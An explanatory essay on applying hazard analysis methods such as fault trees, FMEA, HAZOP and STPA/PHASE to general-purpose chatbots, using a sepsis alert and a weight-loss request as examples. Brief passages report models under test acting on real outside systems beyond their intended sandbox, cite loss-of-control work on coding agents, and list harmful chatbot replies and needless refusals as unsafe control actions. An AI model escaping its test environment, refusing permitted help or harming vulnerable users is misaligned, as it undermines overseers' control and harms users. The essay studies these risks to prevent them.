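# Hazard analysis for general-purpose chatbots

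## What hazard analysis is and how its standard methods work

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that identifies how a system could cause harm before it does. Engineers do it early because changing a drawing costs much less than changing a finished machine. Aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have used it for decades. In the past few years, researchers have begun trying it on products that contain machine learning, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

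Hazard analysis gives its basic terms narrower meanings than everyday speech does. A *loss* is an outcome that some stakeholder finds unacceptable. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, include death, injury, a failed mission, a damaged reputation and a leak of sensitive information. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions outside the system are bad enough. In their example of a nuclear power plant, the release of radioactive material is the hazard and the resulting deaths are the loss. The plant's engineers can control whether the material gets out, but not the wind or how close the nearest city is, which partly determine whether anyone dies.

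The *system boundary* encloses the parts over which the analyst's organisation has some control. Hazards lie inside this boundary, though losses may depend on things outside it. A hazard must also be a state that the designers could rule out without defeating the system's purpose. An aircraft in flight can crash, but aircraft are built to fly, so "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, while "two aircraft closer than the minimum separation" is.

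In ordinary engineering usage, the *risk* of a loss combines how likely it is with how bad it would be. A tank of poisonous gas is the same hazard in a desert as in a town, but the risk is much higher in the town. An engineer can therefore understand a hazard well without knowing the risk, and some methods of hazard analysis never produce a probability.

The analysis produces a list of requirements for the design. Leveson and Thomas write these by restating each hazard as a requirement to prevent it, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must keep minimum separation". They add a second requirement that if aircraft do get too close, someone or something must detect the violation and prevent a collision. Designers then build to these requirements, and testers write test cases from them.

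### Fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP

Analysts still use three older methods for much of this work, and a simple accident shows how they differ. Leveson and Thomas describe a metal tank that corrodes when moisture gets in. The weakened wall gives way under a certain operating pressure, and the fragments injure people or wreck equipment nearby.

Fault tree analysis works backward from the accident. The analyst writes down one undesired "top event", here the rupture of the tank, and asks what could directly cause it. The answers go on the next level down, under a logical AND if the event needs all of them together or a logical OR if any one is enough. Rupture needs a weak wall AND sufficient pressure. The analyst repeats the question for each answer until the branches end in basic events, such as a failed seal, for which there is some data. The finished tree shows which smallest combinations of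 basic events are enough to cause the top event, and the analyst can use it to calculate the probability of that event. Suppose the wall has a 1 in 100 chance of being dangerously weak in a given year, and the pressure a 1 in 50 chance of rising far enough to burst a weak wall. If the two are independent, the chance of rupture under the AND is 1/100 × 1/50, or 1 in 5,000. (Under an OR, two independent events with probabilities *p* and *q* give 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).) If a single fault could both let in damp and raise the pressure, the two would not be independent and the true figure would be much higher. Calculated failure rates can be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose maker expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The method also needs a top event to start from, so a fault tree can only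 explain an accident that somebody has already thought of.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from the parts up to the whole system. The analyst lists every component and its function, then considers how each could fail to perform it. For example, the tank might have a relief valve that should open above a set pressure. It could stick shut, letting pressure build up, or stick open, letting the contents escape. For each of these "failure modes", the analyst records the effect on neighbouring parts and on the whole system, and how an operator would notice. Many versions also score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then rank the failures by the product of the three scores. A variant called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) considers only failures that can lead to a critical loss. The analysis can be no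 more complete than the list of parts and functions it starts from.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what the designers intended and looks for ways the system could deviate from it. The method comes from the chemical industry, where a team goes through the plant drawings section by section. For each section the team states the design intent, for instance that a pump sends dry solvent into the tank at 50 litres a minute. It then applies a fixed set of guide words (*no*, *more*, *less*, *reverse*, *as well as*, *other than*) to that statement. *No* and *more* give "no flow" and "more flow", while *as well as* prompts the team to ask what else might come down the pipe with the solvent, such as water, which would cause corrosion. For every deviation that makes physical sense, the team looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards. The method therefore depends on having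 a clear design intent. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) choose methods for studying AI coding agents and note that HAZOP presupposes well-defined sections of a process, each with a clear purpose.

### Accidents in which no part fails

These methods suit machines whose parts behave the same on the test bench as in the assembled system. Leveson and Thomas think the electromechanical systems for which engineers devised the methods were like that, or close enough. Software changed this. Their best example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut off its descent engines at touchdown. Sensitive sensors on the legs were meant to signal touchdown, but the legs also produced spurious signals when they unfolded. Nobody had included this normal behaviour in the software requirements. The software was not supposed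 to be running at that stage, but its engineers had set it to start early to even out the load on the processor. The spurious signals met the condition for touchdown, so the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Every part in that story worked as designed. An analyst with a parts list could have asked how the leg sensor or the engine might fail, but neither question would have revealed how the accident could happen. The handbook describes similar cases. On one Navy aircraft, the pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the plane ahead, as planned, but the weapons software launched a live one because an antenna was in the dummy's path. In Washington state, cars with a new anti-theft device disabled themselves on a ferry because they were moving with their engines off, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

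People with a method to promote hand-picked these examples, and in hindsight every missed interaction looks findable. A good HAZOP team might have caught some of them. Still, the pattern is real enough that it is hard to attribute to careless use of the older methods.

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, proposed a different model of accidents in the early 2000s. She treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when no person or mechanism keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken. Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, sums up the change as a move from making components more reliable to enforcing constraints on how the whole system behaves. She and John Thomas built a hazard analysis method on this model, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Their handbook claims that in every comparison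 STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. This claim deserves some caution because it comes from the method's developers, and the handbook refers readers only to material from MIT's own STPA workshops for the comparisons.

### The four steps of STPA: a sepsis alert for preterm infants

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) carried out STPA on a real medical product as one of three case studies behind their adaptation of the method for AI systems. The product is an algorithm that a hospital in the Netherlands is developing to estimate the likelihood of late-onset sepsis in very preterm infants before any clinician suspects it. It uses linear regression, a fairly simple statistical model. Late-onset sepsis is a dangerous infection that strikes newborns after the first week of life. Its symptoms resemble those of other conditions,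 and a blood culture, the usual laboratory test, detects it only when it is well advanced. Clinicians therefore often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, which has side effects.

When Rismani and colleagues studied the alert, it was running in "shadow mode", meaning it made predictions for research but clinicians did not use them. They therefore analysed its clinical use by reasoning about how a ward would work with the alert, and had no incidents to check their analysis against.

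STPA begins by defining the purpose of the analysis, which means identifying the losses, the system boundary and the hazards. The paper's supplement lists five losses for the alert.

- L1: loss of life or health of the infant
- L2: loss of time
- L3: loss of reputation or credibility, for the clinicians and the hospital
- L4: loss of patient privacy
- L5: loss of quality, in the care or in the technology

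Rismani and colleagues drew three boundaries, around the collection of data, the development of the model and its use in the clinic. The clinical boundary takes in the alert, the physician, the medical laboratory and the patient. They left the nurse and the parents outside it to keep the analysis simple, though they expected both to play a part in practice. Inside that boundary they found three hazards: the physician misunderstands the algorithm's output, the physician wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, or the physician diagnoses sepsis too late. They then traced each hazard to losses. Late diagnosis, for example, leads to L1, L3 and L5. (A strict reader of the handbook would object to the wording, since Leveson and Thomas want hazards to describe the state of the whole system without naming a component, and the physician is one. "An infant with sepsis goes without a diagnosis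 for too long" would satisfy them.)

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom. A *controller* can be a person, a team or a program. It sends *control actions*, which are commands or constraints, to the process below it and gets *feedback* from that process. Each controller also has a *process model*, its picture of the state of the thing it controls. For a person, this is what they believe about that state. In the sepsis case, the control actions include the physician's order to the laboratory for a blood culture and the diagnosis and prescription for the infant.

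The alert's position in the diagram depends on hospital policy, even though the software is the same. If physicians may ignore the alert, they go at the top of the diagram and the alarm is feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to use the alert, it goes above them and the alarm is a control action, because it constrains what they do.

With the diagram in hand, the analyst takes each control action and asks when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

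- the controller does not give the control action;
- the controller gives it when it should not, or gives the wrong one;
- the controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the action stops too soon or goes on too long.

An order for a blood culture is a single event, so duration does not apply, but the other types of error do. The physician might fail to order a test the infant needs, order an unnecessary one, or order a test at the wrong time. A complete description of an *unsafe control action* has five parts: the controller, the type of error, the control action, the context and the resulting hazard. For example, the physician (controller) does not order (type) a blood culture (control action) while the infant is developing sepsis (context), which leads to late diagnosis (hazard). Rismani and colleagues found twelve unsafe control actions within the clinical boundary.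 Some involve the alert, which could fail to trigger when the risk is high, raise a false alarm, raise a true one late, or raise so many that staff start to ignore them.

The last step is to identify *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen. For example, a competent physician might not order the test because the alarm is missing or late. The physician's information about the infant is then out of date, so the infant seems to be at low risk and there is no apparent reason to send blood to the laboratory. By the time the symptoms are plain, the treatment window has narrowed, and the harm is L1, loss of life or health. "Physician error" would describe the cause poorly, because the physician made a reasonable decision on the information available. For the same reason, retraining the physician would help less than a requirement on how quickly the alarm must reach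 them.

The same case shows why an engineer would use the diagram. Rismani and colleagues point out that an audit of the model alone could find acceptable accuracy and still miss the danger, which arises when an imperfect alert reaches a clinician who trusts it too much or misreads it.

Later steps of STPA regularly reveal hazards that the first one missed, and the analyst goes back to add them. The method also takes time and expertise, which is a large part of why software teams outside the traditional safety-critical industries seldom use it, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025). Two competent teams will produce different analyses, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge about their own. They say that choosing losses, boundaries and controllers takes judgement, and that STPA helps by recording those judgements where others can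 challenge them.

### What a general-purpose chatbot is

The sepsis alert does one job for one kind of patient. Engineers of automated vehicles would say that it has a narrow operational design domain, which is a written description of the conditions under which a system should work properly. A *general-purpose chatbot* is a conversational product that runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. It has no fixed task and no fixed set of inputs or outputs. People use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot and the best-known example, for help with homework, contracts, symptoms, computer code and marital problems through the same text box.

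A chatbot's reply depends on the earlier conversation as well as the latest message, so a question can get one answer at the start and a different one hours later in the same conversation. Many products also have a memory feature that carries details about the user into later conversations. Two people who type the same sentence on the same day may therefore get quite different replies.

By 2026 chatbots not only reply but also search the web, run code and operate other software through plugins, which are connections to outside services. At its developer conference on 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced agents that, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), "can take on ongoing responsibilities". The Chinese-language report *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026) describes them as personal agents that are always on, available at first to subscribers on two of the more expensive plans. It adds that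 a plugin can now be an entire application inside ChatGPT. According to Engadget's live blog *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026), ChatGPT can discover plugins in the middle of a conversation, so the user need not have chosen them beforehand.

The underlying model changes often while the product keeps its name. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI credited GPT-5.4 with record use of its agent features. By the September conference, the company was selling GPT-6 Astra and launching GPT-6.1 Sol, which 赛博禅心 describes as close to Astra in intelligence at a fifth of the price.

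OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its recap of the conference, up from the more than 900 million it reported earlier in the year. It does not explain in the recap how it arrived at this figure, but the number of users would still be very large even if the figure were much too high. At 1.2 billion users, a fault that harmed one user in a million each week would harm 1,200 people a week.

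## Why general-purpose chatbots do not meet the assumptions of these methods

OpenAI tried hazard analysis on a language model before ChatGPT existed. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes the company's analysis of Codex, a model that wrote computer code from a description in ordinary English. An engineer who assesses a pump already knows roughly what pumps can do and how they fail. Nobody knew this about Codex, so the team had to measure what the model could do before considering what might go wrong.

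A general-purpose chatbot is harder to analyse than Codex, which had one kind of job, because the standard methods assume that people know and agree on the losses, that the analyst's organisation controls what is inside the system boundary, that the system has an intended function from which a failure would deviate, and that someone can list the conditions of use. None of these assumptions fully holds for a chatbot, though some hold better than others, and the mismatch affects some methods more than others.

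### A request for a fast weight-loss plan

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a plan to lose ten kilos fast, and it replies with a low daily calorie limit, a list of foods to avoid and advice to weigh in every morning. A healthy adult with ten kilos to lose might follow the plan for a week and give up. A person with an eating disorder now has a set of rules for eating less, and may take the reply as approval. Both users can receive exactly the same text. The hazard depends on both the text and the person reading it, so a reviewer or filter with access only to the text cannot identify it.

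Leveson and Thomas point out that nobody can judge whether an aircraft's brake command is unsafe without knowing the context, because the same command is necessary on landing but dangerous during takeoff. An automatic brake controller can tell which is happening from weight-on-wheels switches, wheel-speed sensors and throttle position. A chatbot has only what the user typed and perhaps some stored details from earlier conversations, so it may not have the context it needs. For example, people with an eating disorder may not mention it, and some do not think they have one.

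STPA can describe the problem quite well. If the control action is "the chatbot answers", all four types of unsafe control action apply:

- the chatbot refuses, and a user whose surgeon wants them to lose weight before an operation tries something worse;
- it gives the plan to a user with an eating disorder;
- it gives the plan first and asks about the user's health afterwards;
- it goes on coaching the user for weeks after they should have stopped losing weight.

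These are all respectable entries for an STPA table. However, the analyst had to think of eating disorders and surgery before writing them.

### Losses that people know and agree on

A fault tree starts from an undesired event that somebody has named, and severity scores in an FMEA mean little until a team agrees on what counts as severe. STPA makes this dependence explicit. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to begin by listing the stakeholders, asking what each one values and turning each value into a loss.

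A vehicle has a long but finite list of stakeholders. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) cite an engineering standard whose list for automated vehicles ranges from drivers and pedestrians to taxi unions and parking enforcers. For frontier AI, by which they mean general-purpose systems that can do a wide range of tasks, they say it can be unclear who will be affected.

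Agreeing on what counts as a loss is even harder. Rismani and colleagues observe that engineers have traditionally used STPA where everyone agrees on what is unsafe, such as an aircraft crashing, whereas people dispute what counts as harm from AI. One of their other case studies concerns image generators that artists use for storyboards. The losses in that study were creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation, and did not include injury or death. An illustrator may feel that creativity has been lost while the film's producer disagrees.

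Khlaaf and colleagues found that the severity categories used in other industries did not fit language models, so they wrote their own around four losses: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discrimination, and errors with real consequences for people's lives (unlike, for example, a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating). Grading harm on their scale is still awkward. "Direct harm" is in the top category, "catastrophic", alongside death and permanent total disability, but their definition of direct harm includes emotional injury, and one of their examples is abusive text that makes someone suffer. Read literally, the scale ranks one cruel reply with a death. They almost certainly did not intend this, but they had no established scale to use instead.

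In the weight-loss case, refusing protects some users' health but overrides other users' autonomy. An analyst using STPA can record both harm to health and loss of autonomy as losses, but runs into difficulty when turning hazards into requirements. The chatbot cannot satisfy both "the chatbot must not give this plan" and "the chatbot must give this plan" unless it can tell the users apart.

This is probably the least damaging of the four problems. A few broad losses would cover most possible complaints, and an analyst can add others later. But a loss as broad as "harm to health" does little to help the analyst identify which replies cause it.

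### Control over what lies inside the boundary

STPA relies on this assumption more than the older methods do, because it defines the boundary by what the designers can control. A chatbot's developer owns the model and usually runs it on computers it owns or rents, but has weaker control over the model than a plant engineer has over a valve. Rismani and colleagues note that developers choose the data and the design but not what the model learns from them. In their study, people who worked with image generators reported having limited ability to interpret or directly control what the models did in use.

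They therefore drew their boundaries around the processes of developing and using a model, where people do make decisions. A boundary around "use of the demo" was still too vague to tell whether a given hazard inside it was controllable, so they narrowed it to making and publishing one particular output, such as a storyboard. Within that boundary, people enter the prompts, set the safety filters and decide whether to publish. This is sensible for one use, but a chatbot's developer would need a very large number of these boundaries.

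The system's outer boundary is also unclear. Ziosi and colleagues describe standards that call for an organisation to work out its role, for example whether it produces an AI system, provides it to others or is a customer. But some large companies are both producers and providers, and a customer that trains a model further for its own purposes becomes something like a producer. There is also no standard way to list which components depend on which others, or who is responsible where they meet, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that this creates blind spots at those points. When ChatGPT finds a plugin in the middle of a conversation, the user may move from one company's responsibility to another's without choosing to.

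Developers are sometimes wrong about where the system boundary is. In several incidents in 2026, models under test acted on real outside systems although their developers had believed the test environment was closed.

### An intended function from which a failure deviates

General-purpose chatbots fit the assumptions of HAZOP least well. The closest thing a chatbot has to a design intent is "the chatbot gives a helpful reply". The guide word *no* then produces "no reply", *more* produces "a longer reply", and *other than* produces "an unhelpful reply". That last deviation includes almost everything that could go wrong, so the team can't use it to narrow their search the way they could use "reverse flow" in a chemical plant to identify a specific pipe to examine.

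FMEA fits chatbots little better, because the model's function is to produce text and its failure mode is to produce the wrong text. Ziosi and colleagues say that engineers developed such techniques for bounded, deterministic systems, which have clear limits and respond the same way to the same input, and that the techniques are hard to apply to general-purpose AI.

Khlaaf and colleagues saw no point in evaluating generated code without a specification to compare it with. Codex users supplied at least a rough one in the request, and they could run the code to see if it worked. There is no such check on the weight-loss plan. The reply is on topic and gives the user what they asked for, so the chatbot may harm someone while doing exactly what its designers wanted.

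STPA should suit chatbots better, since Leveson designed it for accidents in which every part works. But "a user has information that could hurt them" is not a usable hazard, because, like "aircraft in flight", it describes a state that the system cannot avoid if it is to do its job. Anyone who learns how much paracetamol is safe also learns roughly where the danger starts. The analyst has to specify which information, for whom and in what circumstances, which requires knowing how people will use the product.

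Safety standards normally require a statement of intended use, which Ziosi and colleagues treat as a key part of setting the scope of any risk assessment. Under a framework from NIST, the US standards agency, organisations specify why they are developing a system, who its stakeholders are and which settings matter. Ziosi and colleagues argue that developers of frontier AI also have to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, but find that frameworks for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

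Regulators face a similar problem when they sort products by use. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, give chatbots as an example of a limited-risk system under the European Union's AI Act. Limited-risk systems have to meet transparency requirements, while systems used in criminal justice are high-risk and face much stricter rules. But the same chatbot could help one person write a birthday poem and another draft a sentencing recommendation. Lawmakers later added a separate category of systemic risk for general-purpose models, which suggests that they too found the original categories a poor fit.

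### Conditions of use that someone can list

Every unsafe control action in STPA needs a context. Analysts can find contexts by choosing the relevant variables and going through their combinations. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* does this for the command that opens a train door, using five variables: the train's motion, whether there is an emergency, the train's position at the platform, whether anything obstructs the door, and whether the door is already open. If each variable has two values, there are 2⁵ = 32 contexts. With four types of unsafe control action, the table has 128 cells, which a small team could fill in within a day or two.

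Now take "the chatbot answers". Ten variables that could plausibly matter are the user's age, health, mood, expertise, purpose and country, the earlier conversation, the stored memory, the connected tools and whoever else the answer might affect. Giving each of them only five values is crude, but it already produces

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 contexts,

and four types of unsafe control action bring the total to 39,062,500 cells. At a minute per cell, one person would need more than 300 years of full-time work to fill in the table for this single control action.

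No competent analyst would fill in this table cell by cell, but shrinking it requires choosing which variables matter for each hazard. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a short, abstract list of hazards and refining it where necessary, and people who adapt STPA to AI give similar advice. If only three of the ten variables matter for a given hazard, there are 125 contexts and 500 cells, which is tedious but feasible. The analyst still has to pick the right three from 120 possible combinations. Age, health and purpose might be right for the weight-loss plan but would be a poor choice for a question about a rental contract.

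Choosing the values is a more serious problem. An analyst might reasonably list the values of "health" as good, chronically poor, affected by pregnancy, recovering from surgery or unknown. The team could then fill in all 39 million cells without including eating disorders in any of them, and nothing in the finished table would show the omission.

Counting inputs directly gives even larger numbers. Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts exactly 50 tokens long is

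100,000⁵⁰ = (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰.

A 50-token prompt is only a short paragraph. Most possible prompts of that length are gibberish, but if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10⁵⁰ sensible prompts would remain.

Engineers can analyse a system with a huge number of possible inputs by grouping inputs that produce similar behaviour. A tank at 4.01 bar behaves like a tank at 4.02 bar, so one test covers both. With chatbots, similar wording gives much less assurance of similar behaviour. Khlaaf and colleagues found that a single word often made the difference between correct and incorrect code from Codex, an early model. Its successors may be much less sensitive to small changes in wording, but even a perfectly reliable chatbot should respond differently when a user adds "for my daughter" to a request for a weight-loss plan.

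### Acceptance criteria without a rate of harm

A developer with a complete list of hazards would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues contrast frontier AI with industries that have numerical thresholds for acceptable risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

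If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users spent an hour a week with it, the aviation figure of one in a billion per hour would allow about one event a week. That would be an extremely good record if the event were any harmful reply, and perhaps a worrying one if it were a mass poisoning, so the figure is meaningless until someone defines the event. Aviation defines it clearly, and the passengers all want the same thing from the flight.

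Frontier AI developers mostly use *capability thresholds* instead. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as skill at finding weaknesses in computer security, at which a developer commits to extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability is only a proxy for risk, because the likelihood of harm also depends on who has access to the model and what they want. They add that capability thresholds are poorly suited to harms that do not show up in a model's performance, such as violations of fundamental rights. The weight-loss plan is a similar case, since a chatbot needs no remarkable ability to write one.

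Developers also compare a new model with a baseline and consider only the added, or *marginal*, risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use very different baselines, including human performance, the company's previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline changes with every release, total risk can rise substantially even though each increase looks small. For example, if a company accepted any new model up to 5 per cent riskier than the last, the tenth release after the first could be 63 per cent riskier than the first (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

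Khlaaf and colleagues assessed Codex with a standard risk index, which normally combines a hazard's probability with its severity. They could not always get figures for probability, so they used five grades, from "frequent" to "improbable", based on what the model could do in tests. One hazard was that a malicious group might use Codex to help build a weapons system. They graded this as catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. On their scale, that combination was acceptable with management review. If they had graded the same hazard as "occasional", two grades higher, the company would have had to stop operations immediately.

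The grade was reasonable for Codex, but it depended on a limitation that later models have largely lost. By 2026, Carlucci and colleagues could base a hazard analysis on AI coding agents with write access to their own developer's software. Khlaaf and colleagues anticipated the general problem and called for continuous evaluation of the model's capabilities. Rismani and colleagues found across their case studies that retraining, updates or wider use could outpace existing safeguards. They say traditional STPA does not usually consider such causes, because engineers have applied it to systems with fixed capabilities.

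### Severe uncertainty

There is also a philosophical argument that the missing probabilities are more than a gap in the data. A gambler with a fair die knows every possible outcome and its probability. Engineers seldom know this much, but they can often give a range or say how confident they are in an estimate. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, reserve the term *severe uncertainty* for cases where nobody can put a meaningful number on the uncertainty. Some outcomes may still be foreseeable in these cases. Once a model could write code, it was obvious that people would try to get it to write malicious software, but it was much less clear how anyone could give a probability for this before large numbers of people had the model.

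Zanotti and colleagues take their account of risk from disaster planning, which splits risk into three components. *Hazard* is the source of potential harm, such as an earthquake (a looser meaning than in STPA). *Exposure* is the people and property that the harm could reach, and *vulnerability* is how easily they would be harmed. If any of the three is absent, there is no risk. A city cannot prevent an earthquake, but it can reduce exposure by keeping people out of the most dangerous areas and vulnerability by strengthening buildings.

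In the weight-loss example, the reply is the hazard, the people who ask for such plans are the exposure, and the share of them with an eating disorder is a rough measure of vulnerability. Suppose that one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asks for such a plan, and that one in 100 of those people has an eating disorder. Then 12,000 vulnerable people would ask each week. These fractions are made up, and if each could be ten times too high or too low, the number could be anywhere from 120 to 1.2 million.

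Zanotti and colleagues argue that hazard, exposure and vulnerability are all hard to estimate for general-purpose systems, and that the difficulties compound. They call language models "multi-hazard systems" because one model can produce a wrong diagnosis, a bad stock-market prediction or disinformation. People keep finding new uses, which changes who is exposed, and nobody can assess the vulnerability of people affected by a use that nobody has thought of.

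That last point is the strongest part of the argument, but it is less convincing for well-known uses. In 2024, Zanotti and colleagues could fairly call language models an experimental technology, one whose risks are hard to estimate because there is little experience of operating it. But ChatGPT has been available since November 2022, and a company that keeps records of conversations could at least count the requests for diet plans, which would narrow the very wide range above. New models and features make only some of that experience out of date.

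Hazard analysis does not always need probabilities. STPA does not produce any, so severe uncertainty affects it much less than it affects fault-tree calculations and numerical acceptance criteria. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects risk management strategies that work without probabilities. For example, engineers can make a system stronger than necessary, design it to fail safely, or divide it into compartments so that damage cannot spread.

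Every method needs some regularity in how accidents happen. According to the *STPA Primer*, if accidents were totally random, nobody could identify in advance the scenarios that lead to them. Harms from chatbots are not random in this sense. For example, any doctor could explain why a crash diet is bad for someone with an eating disorder. But it is uncertain how many harmful combinations of person and reply exist, and how many of them a team would think of before release.

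### How different cars, search engines and social media are

Some of these problems are much older than chatbots. Carmakers do not control drivers, roads or weather, and they cannot list every condition of use, as became clear when cars disabled themselves on the Washington ferry. But people broadly agree about what a car should do and what counts as a crash. A car also has a small set of controls, and engineers can work out what each one does while the car is moving.

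For decades, search engines have accepted almost any text from almost anyone, including requests for crash diets, and their operators do not write most of the pages in the results. Listing all possible inputs is as hard for a search engine as for a chatbot. But a search engine still has a recognisable function, which is to find relevant pages. A team can carry out a form of HAZOP on that function, using deviations such as no results, outdated results or results from a fraudulent site.

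People disagree even about what counts as a loss on social media. Zanotti and colleagues discuss the recommender systems that choose what each user sees, and list privacy, addiction and manipulation as concerns. The harm to any one person may be small, but a huge number of people are exposed, and a system that promotes products may also exploit its users' weaknesses. An analyst would have trouble defining the losses, the system boundary and the conditions of use. Anyone who claims that chatbots are the first product for which hazard analysis fails therefore has to explain why it did not fail for recommender systems.

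Chatbots differ most clearly from recommenders and search engines in their intended function. Recommenders and search engines select from existing posts or pages, whereas a chatbot composes its answer and can act on it through connected tools. This also affects how the operator can respond when something goes wrong. A search company can inspect a web page that encourages people to starve themselves and remove it from everyone's results. A chatbot's developer can delete a harmful reply, but the chatbot will write a new one for the next user who asks.

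## The case for adapting system-level hazard analysis

Companies often describe harm they had not planned for as an "unintended consequence" of their product. Hong and colleagues point out that the term means only that nobody anticipated the harm, which may still have been foreseeable. They think developers could often have prevented such harms if they had considered them beforehand, and that hazard analysis is a good way to make developers do this. For example, a company could have learned about the harm from a crash diet by asking a doctor.

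Developers already hold meetings about what might go wrong, and some fill in templates. Hong and colleagues accept that templates and structured brainstorming work for fairly obvious harms connected with a product's main purpose. But people in a meeting mostly raise what already worries them. An analyst using STPA has to check every control action for all four types of error, which can raise questions that few people in a meeting would think to ask, such as what happens if the safety team's requirements reach the engineers two weeks after launch.

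Supporters of this view also have a decent answer to the table with 39 million cells. Users can type almost anything, but the company behind the chatbot has a limited number of teams, filters and release decisions. An analyst can diagram who sets the filter's threshold, who decides when a new model is ready, and who, if anyone, reads the complaints, then examine each connection without having to predict individual conversations.

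### PHASE, an adaptation of STPA for AI

Rismani and colleagues developed this approach in a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). They based it on three case studies: the sepsis alert, the storyboard image generators, and an algorithm that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes. The cases differ in how much a person decides. A physician decides what to do about the alert, the insulin algorithm acts on its own, and an artist uses the image generator as a tool. For each case, they drew three system boundaries and a control diagram for each boundary, nine diagrams in all.

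PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA but broadens what the analyst looks for. It starts with three classes of loss. *Safety-critical* losses are the traditional ones, such as death, injury and damage to property. *Performance-related* losses arise when a system works less well than people expect, or costs someone money or reputation. *Sociotechnical* losses are other harms to people and groups, such as loss of privacy or of justice. The losses in the case studies fall into these classes as follows:

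| Class of loss | Sepsis alert | Insulin algorithm | Storyboards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | infant's life or health | patient's life or health | none |
| Performance-related | time, physician's reputation | efficiency, money | efficiency, quality, reputation |
| Sociotechnical | patient's privacy | quality of life, including comfort and autonomy | creativity, diversity, accessibility |

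(The alert's fifth loss, quality, appears only in the supplement and has no class there.)

An engineer who thought only about safety might design an insulin pump that never gives a dangerous dose but leaves patients little say over their own treatment. The wider classes of loss are meant to prevent such omissions. They could also make the list of losses very long, so the guideline suggests four to six and sets a limit of ten.

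PHASE also allows a part of the system to change its place in the control diagram, as the sepsis alert does when a hospital makes it compulsory. The insulin algorithm, by contrast, is always a controller. It sets the size and time of each dose, the pump delivers the dose, and a glucose monitor sends readings back to the algorithm. The diagram includes no direct feedback from the patient to the algorithm or the pump. If the monitor reads too high, the algorithm may give too much insulin, and the diagram includes no way for the patient to correct the dose.

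A chatbot's role in the control structure can change during a conversation. A user who asks it to shorten a letter is controlling it. But if a user reports their weight every morning and eats what the chatbot recommends, the chatbot is the controller and the reported weights are its feedback. That user may have an eating disorder that is missing from the chatbot's process model. An analyst who always places the chatbot at the bottom of the diagram, as a tool that obeys the user, would probably miss this loop.

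The most common unsafe control actions in the case studies were malfunctions, such as a pump that releases too little insulin. Others came from poor decisions by developers or users, or from poor coordination between teams. For the image generators, Rismani and colleagues found 22 unsafe control actions in the preparation of training data alone. Many of these involved both a "responsible ML" team, which sets the requirements for the data, and a product team, which builds the filters that enforce them. In one loss scenario, the responsible ML team has too many reviews to do and delivers its requirements late, so the product team uses default or outdated filters. The finished model may then produce harmful images. Someone testing the model could find these images but would not learn about the backlog of reviews.

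They found another 16 unsafe control actions in the way developers combine an image generator with the filters around it. In one case, the product team gets no feedback from the filter that screens finished images, so it can't tell whether the filter is blocking too much or too little.

For the last step, PHASE adds loss scenarios in which a system's capabilities change and its safeguards do not keep up. Suppose a company tests a chatbot's health safeguards on single questions, then adds a memory feature that lets the chatbot coach someone for months. The safeguards are intact but no longer fit the product. The guideline advises analysts to update their work, especially when the control diagram changes. A chatbot company following that advice could update its analysis too rarely, because replacing the model usually leaves the diagram unchanged. It would do better to reopen the analysis for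 every new model.

Rismani and colleagues report that their analysis of image generators found well-known hazards, such as sexual images made without the subject's consent, and some that they had not seen described before. One of these was the effect that filters based on English words have on how vocabulary changes. The lead author compared the hazards with published research and consulted experts, which is a reasonable way to catch implausible entries but is much less useful for finding missing ones. The structure they analyzed was also partly guesswork, because they had limited information about how companies prepare data for image generators. They worked from interviews and the public documentation of one model, Parti, and their diagram shows how such a company might plausibly work.

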